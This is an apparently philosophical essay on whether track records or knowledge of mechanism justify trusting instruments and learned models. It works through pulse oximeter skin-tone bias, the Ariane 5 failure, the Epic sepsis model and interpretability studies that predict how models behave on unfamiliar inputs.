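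The 97% figure also depends on which class of cases is used, because it weights every angle equally even though buses are rarely upside down. The same model could do well on images from a camera beside a motorway and badly on images from the scene of a crash.

Which past uses count as evidence can also change over time. Programs that predicted demand for products worked well until the COVID-19 pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks. Fraud-detection programs had learned to flag sudden purchases of garden equipment, but during the pandemic many honest customers took up gardening. At that point, anyone who counted all past uses would still have judged both kinds of program reliable.

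The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, which covers situations like the one at hand. Buijsman argues that justification depends on a local kind of reliability, because people can form justified beliefs by relying on learned models where those models work well, even though almost none of the models are reliable over all possible inputs.

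The weak premise is that a model's success rate within a narrow field can justify people in trusting it. Buijsman supports this by pointing out that models often outperform people within such a field, for example in estimating the prices of the kinds of house they were trained on. Duede would deny that a success rate is enough to justify that trust, whatever range of cases it covers.

### Describing the process more finely

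Another way to deal with the case of the overturned bus is to describe the process in more detail. "Believing the model's output about upright vehicles" is reliable even if "believing the model's output" is not. Buijsman thinks the leading accounts of how to describe a process don't allow this. On Juan Comesaña's account, the description depends on the believer's evidence, which here is always that the model produced a certain output. On Jack Lyons's account, it depends on the steps in the believer's thinking, which are the same whichever way up the bus is. Martin Jönsson tested how people describe such processes and found that they use broad verbs like "seeing" and "hearing" and seldom mention particular conditions.

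James Beebe's account does allow finer descriptions. It divides a process by any factor that affects its success rate, until no such factor is left. Buijsman objects, following Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson, that this division goes on until each class contains only successes or only failures. He illustrates this with Lyons's example of someone who multiplies two numbers by adding them. With positive whole numbers, this works only for 2 × 2. It is right in one case out of 100 if both numbers run from 1 to 10, one in nine if they run from 1 to 3, and one in four if they are 1 or 2. If the class contains only 2 × 2, the method is perfectly reliable, but nobody should trust it.

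This is a good reason not to choose the class by looking at the results, but a weaker reason to reject a description picked in advance, such as "upright vehicles". Buijsman accepts that, in theory, any narrower range could be redescribed as a narrower process. The distinction makes no difference to a person deciding whether to believe the model about a particular bus, because either way she has to decide which other buses to count.

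### Similar inputs and similar answers

Buijsman proposes measuring reliability over inputs that are sufficiently similar to the actual one. One of his examples is a program that classified faces as male or female. It was right about 99% of the time for white men but only 65.3% for the group it handled worst. The faces most similar to a white man's are those of other white men, so a user is justified in believing the program's answer about him. The program is much less accurate on faces similar to a Black woman's, so the user isn't justified in believing its answer about her.

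Peter Graham suggested measuring reliability in normal circumstances instead. Buijsman objects that nearly all of these faces are normal, and that the program's makers intended it for everyone, so "normal" doesn't separate the faces the program handles well from the others.

He also wants to restrict the range by the content of the answer. Some vision models are good at recognising teapots and hammers but bad at recognising screens and printers. If such a model reports a printer, the relevant past cases are those where it reported a printer or missed one, not those involving teapots.

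Finally, the reliability must not be accidental. In a story by David Henderson and Terence Horgan, Fortuna sees her first barn, which is yellow, and concludes that every yellow building is a barn. She lives in a region full of fake barns where all the yellow buildings, and only those, are real barns. Her method never fails there, but only by luck. Buijsman says a process avoids this kind of luck if someone has adjusted or trained it for the cases in question, though he leaves a full account of accidental reliability for later.

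### Similar in which respects

The proposal depends on the word "similar". *Complexly Based Beliefs* notes that the philosopher Timothy Williamson has acknowledged that his theory of knowledge faces the generality problem because it also appeals to similar cases. Any two things are alike in some ways and different in others. A person easily recognizes a bus on its side as a bus, though nearly every pixel in the picture has changed. Yet changing a single pixel, which makes no difference to a person, can change a model's answer.

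Buijsman mentions a formula from research on learned models that measures the distance between two inputs. It divides the difference in each variable by how much that variable typically varies in the data, then adds up the results. Suppose the owner of a thermometer in Naples applied this to a trip to Siberia. His past temperatures centred on 60 °F and typically varied by 10 degrees, so a temperature of −60 °F would be 12 units away. But the thermometer had never left his house, so the typical variation in its longitude was zero, and dividing by zero makes the change in longitude infinitely large. He could leave longitude out of the formula only if he already knew that it doesn't affect thermometers.

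In one of Buijsman's examples, young birds of some species recognise their parents partly by a red spot on the beak. To measure how reliable this process is, he would include parents with slightly different beaks, or in different light, but not parents with a green spot, because the process uses the colour red. This choice also depends on process knowledge. Someone with only a list of the birds' successes would not know to treat the colour of the spot differently from the shape of the beak.

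Buijsman can reply, as Goldman would, that the believer doesn't have to be able to work this out. But that reply doesn't help someone who wants to know whether to trust an instrument today.

Someone who doesn't know how the instrument works can still sort its past uses by their conditions and see whether the success rates differ. The clinic could discover this way that its program does badly on feet. This method works only if somebody recorded the conditions and there are enough cases of each.

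### Three cases in 300

Suppose an instrument has been right in 300 randomly chosen uses. By the 3/*n* rule, its overall failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If some condition was present in 1% of those uses, about three of the successes came from it. For three uses, the calculation behind that rule gives 1 − 0.05^(1/3), so the instrument might fail up to 63% of the time in that condition. The other 297 successes don't lower this figure unless there is some reason to think the condition makes no difference. The overall limit of 1% doesn't lower it either, since an instrument that always failed in this condition and never otherwise would have an overall failure rate of exactly 1%.

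Getting a better figure takes many more uses:

| Total uses without a failure | Uses in a condition that makes up 1% of the total | Highest failure rate in that condition, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 26% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 1.0% |

A track record is less likely to cover every combination of conditions than every condition separately. Ten conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 1,024 ways, so 300 uses can't cover them all. Counting only the past uses that closely resemble the next one makes the evidence more relevant but leaves fewer uses to judge from.

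Sorting the record in every possible way also produces false alarms. If someone sorts it by 20 unrelated conditions that make no difference, and tests each with a method that wrongly finds an effect 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to matter. Someone who knows something about how the instrument works can choose in advance a few conditions that are likely to matter and collect more cases of them.

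### How a pulse oximeter works

The makers of the pulse oximeter had good reason to do this. The device clips onto a fingertip and estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. As *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues, 2025) explains, it shines red and infrared light into the finger and measures how much reaches a detector. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more red light and less infrared than haemoglobin with oxygen, so the device can estimate saturation by comparing the two.

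Skin, bone and veins absorb light as well. But each heartbeat pushes more blood into the arteries, so the part of the signal that rises and falls with the pulse comes mainly from arterial blood. For each colour, the device divides this pulsing part by the steady part. It then divides one result by the other:

*R* = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared).

The makers can't work out the exact saturation for each *R* from physics alone, so they fit a curve by experiment. Healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while staff draw blood from an artery and measure its saturation directly. The makers then match these values with the *R* that the device recorded at the same moments. A rough textbook version of the curve is 110 − 25*R*, which gives a saturation of 97.5% when *R* is 0.5 and 85% when *R* is 1.

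The curve therefore summarises past uses on a particular group of people. The technology was first developed on people who were not racially diverse. Makers also don't usually check the accuracy of readings below a saturation of 70%.

The formula alone suggests that skin colour shouldn't matter. If melanin, the pigment in dark skin, blocks half of the red light, the pulsing and steady parts are both halved and *R* stays the same. Someone who understood the formula but nothing else about the device could reasonably have concluded that the curve would work for everybody.

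A red light-emitting diode emits a range of wavelengths, not the single wavelength the argument assumes, and melanin absorbs more of the shorter ones. The light that gets through therefore has a slightly longer average wavelength, which haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less strongly. This makes *R* too low and the reading too high. The effect should be greatest when oxygen is low, because the blood then contains more haemoglobin without oxygen.

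Putcha and colleagues tested the effect of skin pigment using Hampshire pigs, which have both dark and light patches. They could measure both kinds of skin on the same animal, which rules out many other differences between subjects. Under pigmented skin, the red signal responded less to changes in oxygen, and so did the device's output. This is good evidence that pigment itself can cause the error, although the researchers used their own device, which measured reflected light. Fingertip oximeters usually measure light that has passed through the finger.

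### Low oxygen that the oximeter misses

In 2020 the physician Michael Sjoding and colleagues measured how often oximeters missed low oxygen in hospital patients. They used records from patients receiving extra oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital between January and July 2020, and from intensive care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of them, and counted low oxygen as missed if the oximeter read between 92% and 96% while the true saturation was below 88%.

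| Patients | Oximeter readings of 92–96% | True saturation below 88% | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, Black | 749 | 88 | 11.7% |
| Michigan, white | 2,778 | 99 | 3.6% |
| 178 hospitals, Black | 939 | 160 | 17.0% |
| 178 hospitals, white | 8,795 | 546 | 6.2% |

Adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patients' circulation hardly changed the Michigan figures. Without the division by race, the figure would have been 5.3%, too high for white patients and less than half the true figure for Black patients. A doctor who knew only the overall rate would have been badly misled about a Black patient with a reading of 94%.

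Race may still not be the right way to divide the record. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a study of one manufacturer's devices, objects that Sjoding's group combined oximeters from many manufacturers, so their result may not hold for any particular model. It also cites a study of COVID-19 patients by Crooks and colleagues, in which oximeters read too high by an average of 5.8% in Asian patients, 3.9% in Black patients and 2.4% in white patients when the true saturation was between 85% and 89%. If pigment fully explained the error and race were a good guide to pigment, the error should have been largest in Black patients.

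An earlier reading from the same patient might seem the most similar past use, so a nurse might trust an oximeter in the afternoon if it agreed with a blood test in the morning. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* tested this idea with data from general wards in the US Veterans Health Administration from 2013 to 2019. Recent agreement gave some reassurance that a patient's saturation wasn't below 88% when a later reading looked normal, but it gave less for Black patients than for white patients. One explanation is that the error can grow as oxygen falls, so a check made while the patient is fairly well may not show how far off the device will be when the patient gets worse.

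It is less clear how much harm the missed cases do. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found insufficient evidence for firm conclusions about racial differences in harm. But in the studies it covers, patients whose low oxygen went undetected fairly consistently had worse outcomes than other patients.

### Measuring skin tone directly

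Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had supplied to COVID-19 patients at home. They studied 903 patients in 24 intensive care units, selecting them so that people with dark skin were well represented. They measured skin tone with a handheld instrument that analyses reflected light, rather than using race as a stand-in, and compared more than 11,000 oximeter readings with blood samples.

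At the same true saturation, the readings averaged only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, depending on the model, but this small difference had a large effect on missed cases. The home scheme told patients to seek medical help if the reading was 94% or lower. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters read above 94% in 1.2 to 26.9% of measurements for light skin and 7.6 to 62.2% for dark skin. Patients with dark skin also had fewer false alarms, so Martin and colleagues reject the view that oximeters simply work worse on them.

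A made-up example shows how a small shift in average error can matter so much. Suppose the true saturation is 92% and a device's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, averaging 91% for light skin and 92% for dark skin. A reading above 94% is more than three points above the average for light skin, which happens 6.7% of the time, but only more than two points above the average for dark skin, which happens 15.9% of the time.

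Manufacturers' standards use a score called the accuracy root mean square, the square root of the average squared error. In this example the score is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, for light skin and 2.0 for dark skin. A lower score is better, so the device appears more accurate for dark skin, even though it misses more than twice as many cases in that group. Martin and colleagues found that the score was similarly insensitive in real devices because random error dominates it. The current international standard relies on this score alone and requires data from just ten people, with no rule about their skin tone.

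The study's own findings also may not generalize. Its sample was critically ill patients, but the devices were meant for people at home. Critically ill patients often have poor blood flow in their fingers, which can make the effect of skin tone worse, so the results may overstate the problem for home users. The results also don't necessarily apply to the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use. Two earlier studies, each with about 400 patients, disagreed about whether skin tone affects accuracy at all, though both relied on subjective judgements of skin tone.

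Martin and colleagues advise doctors to give more weight to trends than to single readings, particularly for patients with darker skin. Following the trend would remove a constant error. But all five devices read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones, so when a patient's oxygen falls, the reading tends to fall by less, and a doctor following the trend could underestimate the drop.

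### Decades of warnings

Some of this was already known. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises an article by Michael Lipnick and colleagues, who note that the first reports of oximeter problems in people with darker skin appeared nearly 40 years ago. In 2005 Philip Bickler and colleagues found that some oximeters read too high in healthy volunteers with dark skin, and later that the error was largest at saturations below 80%.

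The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, partly addressed this in 2013 by recommending that makers include at least two people with dark skin in their tests, or 15% of the volunteers if that was more. A device that worked well on two such people could still work badly on up to 78% of people with dark skin, by the same calculation that gives 63% for three.

The FDA issued a public warning in 2021, after the Michigan results, and its advisers met in 2022 and 2024. The agency's draft recommendations, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), call for testing on at least 150 healthy volunteers, with at least a quarter in each of three bands of skin tone. None of them should be people whose data the maker used to fit the curve. The overall accuracy score should be below 3%. The average error should differ between the bands by less than 1.5 percentage points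 when the true saturation is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%.

The draft is a clear improvement because it divides the test results by the condition that matters. Martin and colleagues still think 1.5 points may be too generous, because in their study differences of about that size accompanied large differences in missed cases. The draft also mainly covers new devices, though MedTech Dive reports that the FDA wants makers to re-evaluate oximeters already on the market.

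The recommendations are not yet in force. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists them among documents still in development. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency made finishing them a second-tier priority for the following year. Companies continue to advertise the overall score. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports a score of 1.6% across diverse skin tones for a newly cleared sensor. That is well below the 3% limit, but by itself it doesn't show how often the sensor misses low oxygen in people with dark skin.

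Process knowledge protects users only if it changes the instrument, the test or the instructions. Some researchers knew for decades that skin pigment could affect oximeter readings, but most of the people relying on oximeters either didn't know or had no way to correct for it. An article about the problem doesn't help a nurse interpret a reading of 94% if neither she nor the manufacturer has acted on it.

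The oximeter case is also a problem for defenders of track records, because doctors had used the devices an enormous number of times but seldom learned whether a reading was right. Putcha and colleagues cite a 2018 study of emergency patients with chronic lung disease in which only 1.1% had an arterial blood test. Even where hospitals had both oximeter readings and blood tests, somebody had to think of comparing them by race, and the records from the 178 hospitals were about five years old when Sjoding's group did so.

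The early suspicion about pigment didn't show how large the error was, and the argument that melanin cancels out of *R* made it easy to assume it was negligible. Measuring the error took thousands of blood samples. But the suspicion did show which samples to collect, and manufacturers could have started collecting them in the 1980s by recruiting more volunteers with dark skin.

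## Can changed conditions be detected without knowing the mechanism?

Blood tests exposed the pulse oximeter's error without anyone needing a theory of how melanin absorbs light. This is a problem for the argument from undetected change, which relies on the claim that people need process knowledge to tell which changes matter. But hospitals seldom have a correct value to compare with an instrument's reading. Without one, what a user can notice depends on what has changed.

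### Changed inputs and changed relations

Suppose a hospital uses a learned model to predict which pneumonia patients will die. The patients may change; for instance, more of them may be elderly. Or the patients may stay similar while the relation between their records and their outcomes changes. In Caruana's data, asthmatics did well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital ended that policy, new patients' records would look the same as before, but more asthmatics would die.

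Let *X* be an input, such as a patient's record, and *Y* the correct answer. The probability of getting a particular record together with a particular outcome is

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) × P(*Y*|*X*).

Statisticians call a change in the distribution of inputs, P(*X*), covariate shift. Ending the asthma policy alters P(*Y*|*X*), the relation between inputs and the truth, a change they often call concept drift.

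If only the relation changes, no monitor can notice it from the model's inputs and outputs. The model is a fixed function *f*, so for any set *A* of outputs,

P(*f*(*X*) is in *A*) = P(*X* is in *B*),

where *B* is the set of inputs that lead to an output in *A*. If the inputs have the same distribution as before, the right side hasn't changed, so the left side hasn't either. The same reasoning applies to an alarm that someone calculates from a whole series of inputs and outputs, as long as every series of inputs is as likely as it used to be. An alarm that went off on one day in 100 before the change will still go off on one day in 100 afterwards, however many patients the model now gets wrong.

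This proof also covers what happens inside the model, because its internal activity depends only on the input. A hospital could watch and understand every number in the network without detecting the change. Knowing how the model works might still help indirectly. Someone who knew that it treats asthma as a good sign would have a reason to check whether asthmatics still go to intensive care, but she would have to ask the hospital.

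Checking recent predictions against the correct answers reveals the change much more directly. Suppose the model's accuracy has dropped from 95% to 85%. The hospital checks 100 randomly chosen recent predictions and raises an alarm if it finds ten or more errors. The chance of an alarm was 2.8% before the drop and is 94.5% after it. The person checking doesn't need to know anything about the model or about asthma.

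But she would not learn what had gone wrong. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom Durán quotes, complains that when deep learning fails, nobody can tell whether the fault is in the program, the method or a changed environment. The answers may also come too late. A hospital learns within weeks whether a pneumonia patient has died, but a rocket's operators may not learn that its flight computer is wrong until they lose the rocket.

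### When more data makes an estimate worse

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, simulated an instrument that slowly drifts away from the truth. Reading number *t* is

*y*ₜ = *θ* + *ε*ₜ + *b*ₜ,

where *θ* is the true value, *ε*ₜ is random noise and *b*ₜ is the drift. They set the true value to 0, the standard deviation of the noise to 1 and, in the main simulation, the drift to 0.002*t*. A standard procedure that makes no allowance for drift then estimated the true value from all the readings so far.

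That estimate is nearly the average of the readings. After *n* readings, the drift has raised the average by about 0.001*n*, while the random error has shrunk to about 1/√*n*. The estimate therefore improves at first, but after about 80 readings, more data tends to make it worse. After 1,000 readings, the estimate is off by about 1, while the uncertainty calculated by the procedure is 0.03.

Engineers often deal with drift by ignoring old readings. Zhang and Li tried using only the latest 200, but this didn't remove the error. Here it makes the error larger, because the latest readings have drifted furthest. By the 1,000th reading, the estimate from the last 200 is off by about 1.8.

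Zhang and Li's simulations don't support their conclusion that no internal check can detect such an error. They checked only the mean and variance of the residuals, which are the differences between the readings and the final estimate. The mean is always zero, because the final estimate is the average of the readings. Comparing the first 500 readings with the last 500 would have shown that their averages differ by about 1, which is about 16 times the standard error. Zhang and Li also offer a proof, but in it they assume that nobody can identify the drift from the readings. The proof also covers only drifts whose running average approaches a fixed value, so it doesn't apply to the simulated drift of 0.002*t*, whose running average keeps growing.

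In Zhang and Li's real example, the Sloan Digital Sky Survey has photographed one strip of sky repeatedly over many years, and the average colour of a selected group of stars in it seems to have drifted steadily. They found this with a simple internal check, plotting colour against year. The plot can't show whether the stars or the measurements changed. Zhang and Li attribute the drift to the measurements because physics gives no reason to expect the stars' average colour to change, so they rely on knowledge of the stars rather than of the telescope.

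The conclusion does hold for a constant error, like that of the thermometer with its scale printed two degrees too high.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A program can compare new inputs with old ones and warn users when they differ. The warning is useful only if it flags the inputs on which the instrument fails, and this is hard to arrange. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues studied models that estimate how probable a picture is. Models fitted to small photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the photographs, so a warning system based on these estimates would not have flagged the house numbers.

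Another approach uses a model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) reports that such methods scored between 50% and 55% at separating right answers from wrong ones when the inputs were rotated, displaced or noisy. Guessing would score 50%. A method that tracks how activity changes from one layer of the network to the next scored 79%, give or take 25 points, so it evidently did badly in some of the tests.

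*Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (2026) describes a related measure, the difference between a network's internal patterns on unseen samples and its patterns on the training samples. The larger the difference, the more accuracy the network tends to lose. The measure could warn of new cameras or new kinds of patient. It would not detect the end of the asthma policy, which leaves the inputs, and therefore the internal patterns, unchanged.

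### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked.

The part of the software that aligned the system before lift-off calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 picks up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in flight, so the number grew too large to convert. The computer treated this as a failure and shut down. The backup computer, which ran the same software, had shut down 72 milliseconds earlier for the same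 reason. The rocket's main computer then processed diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned so sharply that it began to break apart, which set off its self-destruct system.

The alignment calculation had no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5. On Ariane 4 it kept running for a while so that a launch could resume quickly if someone stopped the countdown in the last few seconds, which was useful once, in 1989. The Board presumes that the engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. That reasoning relies on a track record from a slower trajectory.

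The engineers did have process knowledge, however. They had searched the code for operations that could fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's requirements. The engineers had therefore identified the variable that later caused the failure, but they did not know how large its value would become on Ariane 5.

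Durán claims that formal verification would have caught the error, but the proof might well have succeeded if the specification had contained Ariane 4's speeds. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, disputes the Board's emphasis on software errors for a similar reason. He argues that the real faults lay in how the project captured its assumptions about the rocket's environment and sized the computing system to match. He wants engineers to prove that a whole system fits its stated assumptions before writing the code.

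According to the Board, engineers could have exposed the failure on the ground by putting the system on a turntable and feeding it simulated signals for the expected Ariane 5 flight. They could have run this test without knowing that the conversion existed, as long as they knew that Ariane 5 flies differently from Ariane 4, which everyone on the project did.

The project had planned to include the real reference systems in its full flight simulations but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because the equipment was already considered fully qualified. The journalist Tim Furniss reports that the manager of the Cluster project, whose four satellites were on board, said management had refused to approve a system test when it decided to reuse the Ariane 4 equipment. After the failure, the Board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment function at lift-off. Its second was to run complete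 simulations before any mission, with realistic inputs and as much real equipment as possible (ESA, *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*).

The computer also detected the abnormal number by itself, but detecting a problem is of little use if the planned response assumes the wrong kind of fault. The computer shut down because its designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, for which switching to a backup makes sense. The Board suggests it could have kept sending its best estimates of the rocket's orientation instead.

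### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a machine-learning model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, often without checking how well it worked on their own patients.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with the outcomes of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured the AUC, which is how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan the AUC was 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all stays.

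The researchers checked the proprietary model without needing to know how it worked. They needed only its scores and a defensible way of deciding who had sepsis. Their study also shows why a hospital might not notice the problem in daily use, since alerts look much the same whether or not they are right.

Checking the sepsis model's inputs might have raised suspicion earlier. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) mention in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well partly by repeating the doctor's judgment. They also mention that Epic had compared the model with nonclinical outcome labels, and that it may not have transferred well between hospitals.

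Someone reading the formula could have guessed that antibiotics would be a problem, but not how much they would matter in a given hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside evaluations of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The model's coefficients were fixed, yet its performance ranged from slightly worse than chance to as good as Epic's own best figure.

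In another study, Wong and colleagues found that the number of daily sepsis alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43% in the spring of 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. Counting alerts would have shown that something had changed, but not whether more patients had sepsis or the model was flagging COVID-19 as sepsis.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust to its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment:

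| Health system | AUC | Score at which alerts catch 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version did better at every one. But the alert levels differed greatly between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's level of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases, perhaps many more, and it could have discovered this only from its own patients' outcomes. Wong and colleagues therefore advise each hospital to run its own check.

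In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study exposed the problem, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model.

### Chest X-rays

Looking inside the model played a larger part with models meant to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Researchers had often taken X-rays of patients with the disease from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so a model could do well just by recognising which collection a picture came from.

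In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee trained models on data of this kind. The models did almost perfectly on held-back pictures from the same collections and much worse on pictures from other hospitals. The researchers then mapped which parts of each picture most influenced the output. The maps highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the picture and the letters that technicians add to mark the patient's left or right side.

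The test at other hospitals had exposed the failure before the maps explained it, but DeGrave's group argue that such tests aren't enough, because an irrelevant mark may also be a good guide in the new hospital. Suppose two hospitals both use portable machines to X-ray their sickest patients in bed. A model that recognises the portable machine will do well at both and badly at a third that uses it for everyone. Durán mentions a model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It would also pass a test anywhere that photographers usually find wolves in snow.

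This case is better evidence for the value of knowing the process than the other two, because the maps can reveal a dependence before it causes errors in any test. The Google researchers' pictures of dumbbells with arms can do the same.

Removing one such dependence may not help elsewhere. In 2024 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues studied models that detect disease in medical images, including six collections of chest X-rays. The models picked up patients' demographic characteristics, such as race, and used them as shortcuts. The researchers could correct a model to spread its errors more evenly across groups in the original data, but the correction often failed to carry over to new hospitals. The models that were fairest in new hospitals were often those whose internal activity contained the least demographic information. In this case, examining a model's internal activity was a better guide to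 its behaviour in new conditions than its results in the old ones.

### Predicting behaviour from a model's internals

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility more cleanly. They trained 270 small networks to judge strings of brackets. In training, every string either had its brackets properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like "((()". A network could get all of these right by counting brackets or by checking that they nest. The two rules give different answers only for strings like "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, and the training data included no such strings.

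All the networks got at least 99% of familiar strings right. On the new strings, some counted brackets and others mostly followed the nesting rule. Another 18 looked only at the first bracket, a rule that none of them used on familiar strings. Their track records did not reveal these differences.

The researchers then looked at attention heads, the parts of such a network that determine how much weight it gives to each symbol. Using only familiar strings, they found that some networks had a head that picked out the places where more brackets had closed than opened. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head classified most of the new strings by the nesting rule. However, only 68% of the networks that did so had such a head.

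Simple facts about how the networks were built, such as the number of layers, predicted the rule better than the heads did on networks the researchers had set aside, with an AUC of 0.95 against 0.85. But when the researchers set aside all the networks built with a particular combination of settings, the AUC fell to 0.54 for the construction facts, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, and to 0.73 for the heads.

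The heads could predict a behaviour without causing it. When Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly, networks with one type of bracket-tracking head became worse at the nesting rule, but networks with another type became better at it. The second type was therefore a good sign that a network would follow the rule, even though the heads themselves worked against it. The researchers accept this because they want to predict behaviour and don't insist on having found the true mechanism.

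The experiment is limited in what it can show about process knowledge, because the researchers knew both rules in advance and had found a correlation across many networks whose behaviour on the new strings they could check. Anyone who knows both rules can give a network "())(" and see what it does. Looking inside the network would be more valuable where nobody can run that test or has thought of it, but then it's also harder to know what to look for.

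In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used the causes of a language model's answers to predict whether they were right. In one task, the model is asked whether an item's price lies between two limits. The researchers first found where the model stores the results of the comparisons it needs. They then copied the values stored there for a new question into the model's processing of old questions that it was known to answer correctly. If the output changed as it should, the model was probably still using its usual method, so they predicted that its answer to the new question was right.

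When the prices were in lira instead of dollars, this approach separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's confidence. It was the best method in eight of ten tests with altered inputs. Its advantage was smaller on tasks whose mechanism the researchers only partly knew, and in one test with longer prompts, the model's confidence did better, with an AUC of 0.93 compared with 0.86. *Legible Failures* (2026) reports that a detector fitted once to models' internal activity kept an average advantage of 0.10 over the models' confidence when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distraction changed.

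Understanding how a model gets things right may be little help in predicting how it goes wrong. Researchers often try to explain a model's behaviour on a task by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task when they replace the activity of everything else with stand-in values. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, examined circuits for a task in which a model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Four circuits gave the same answer as the full model in 97% to 99.5% of the cases it got right, but in only 11% to 42% of the cases it got wrong. The only options were the two names, so whenever a circuit disagreed with the model on a case the model got wrong, the circuit gave the right answer. An engineer who relied on such a circuit to predict the model's failures would miss most of them.

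The missing causes were in the network, though. Zhang and colleagues searched for parts that the best-known circuit had left out, added 63 of them, and tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new sentences. The model got 225 of these wrong. The original circuit reproduced 32 of the errors and the enlarged one reproduced 169, and it did almost as well as the original on the sentences the model got right. But they used known errors to find those parts, and people entering new conditions don't yet have any errors to use.

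An explanation of a model may also stop being accurate when the inputs change. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) starts from the problem that a set of internal features learned from familiar text can miss the ones a model uses on unfamiliar text, such as text in another language. *Position* (2026), an argument for studying how models develop during training, recommends testing explanations on altered inputs where the supposed mechanism should still work but likely shortcuts should fail.

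*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest, now under way, in which entrants predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it, such as the same triangle with different side lengths. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The organisers tried two simple methods on one model. A classifier that used the model's internal activity was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), and one that used signs of the model's confidence as it worked was right 69% of the time (±10 points).

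## Do instruments built on known laws cope better with new conditions?

People could use instruments whose principles they already know instead of looking inside learned models for signs of failure. Weather forecasting is a good test of whether this helps, because meteorologists now use both kinds of instrument on the same weather and find out within days which was closer.

### How the two kinds of forecast work

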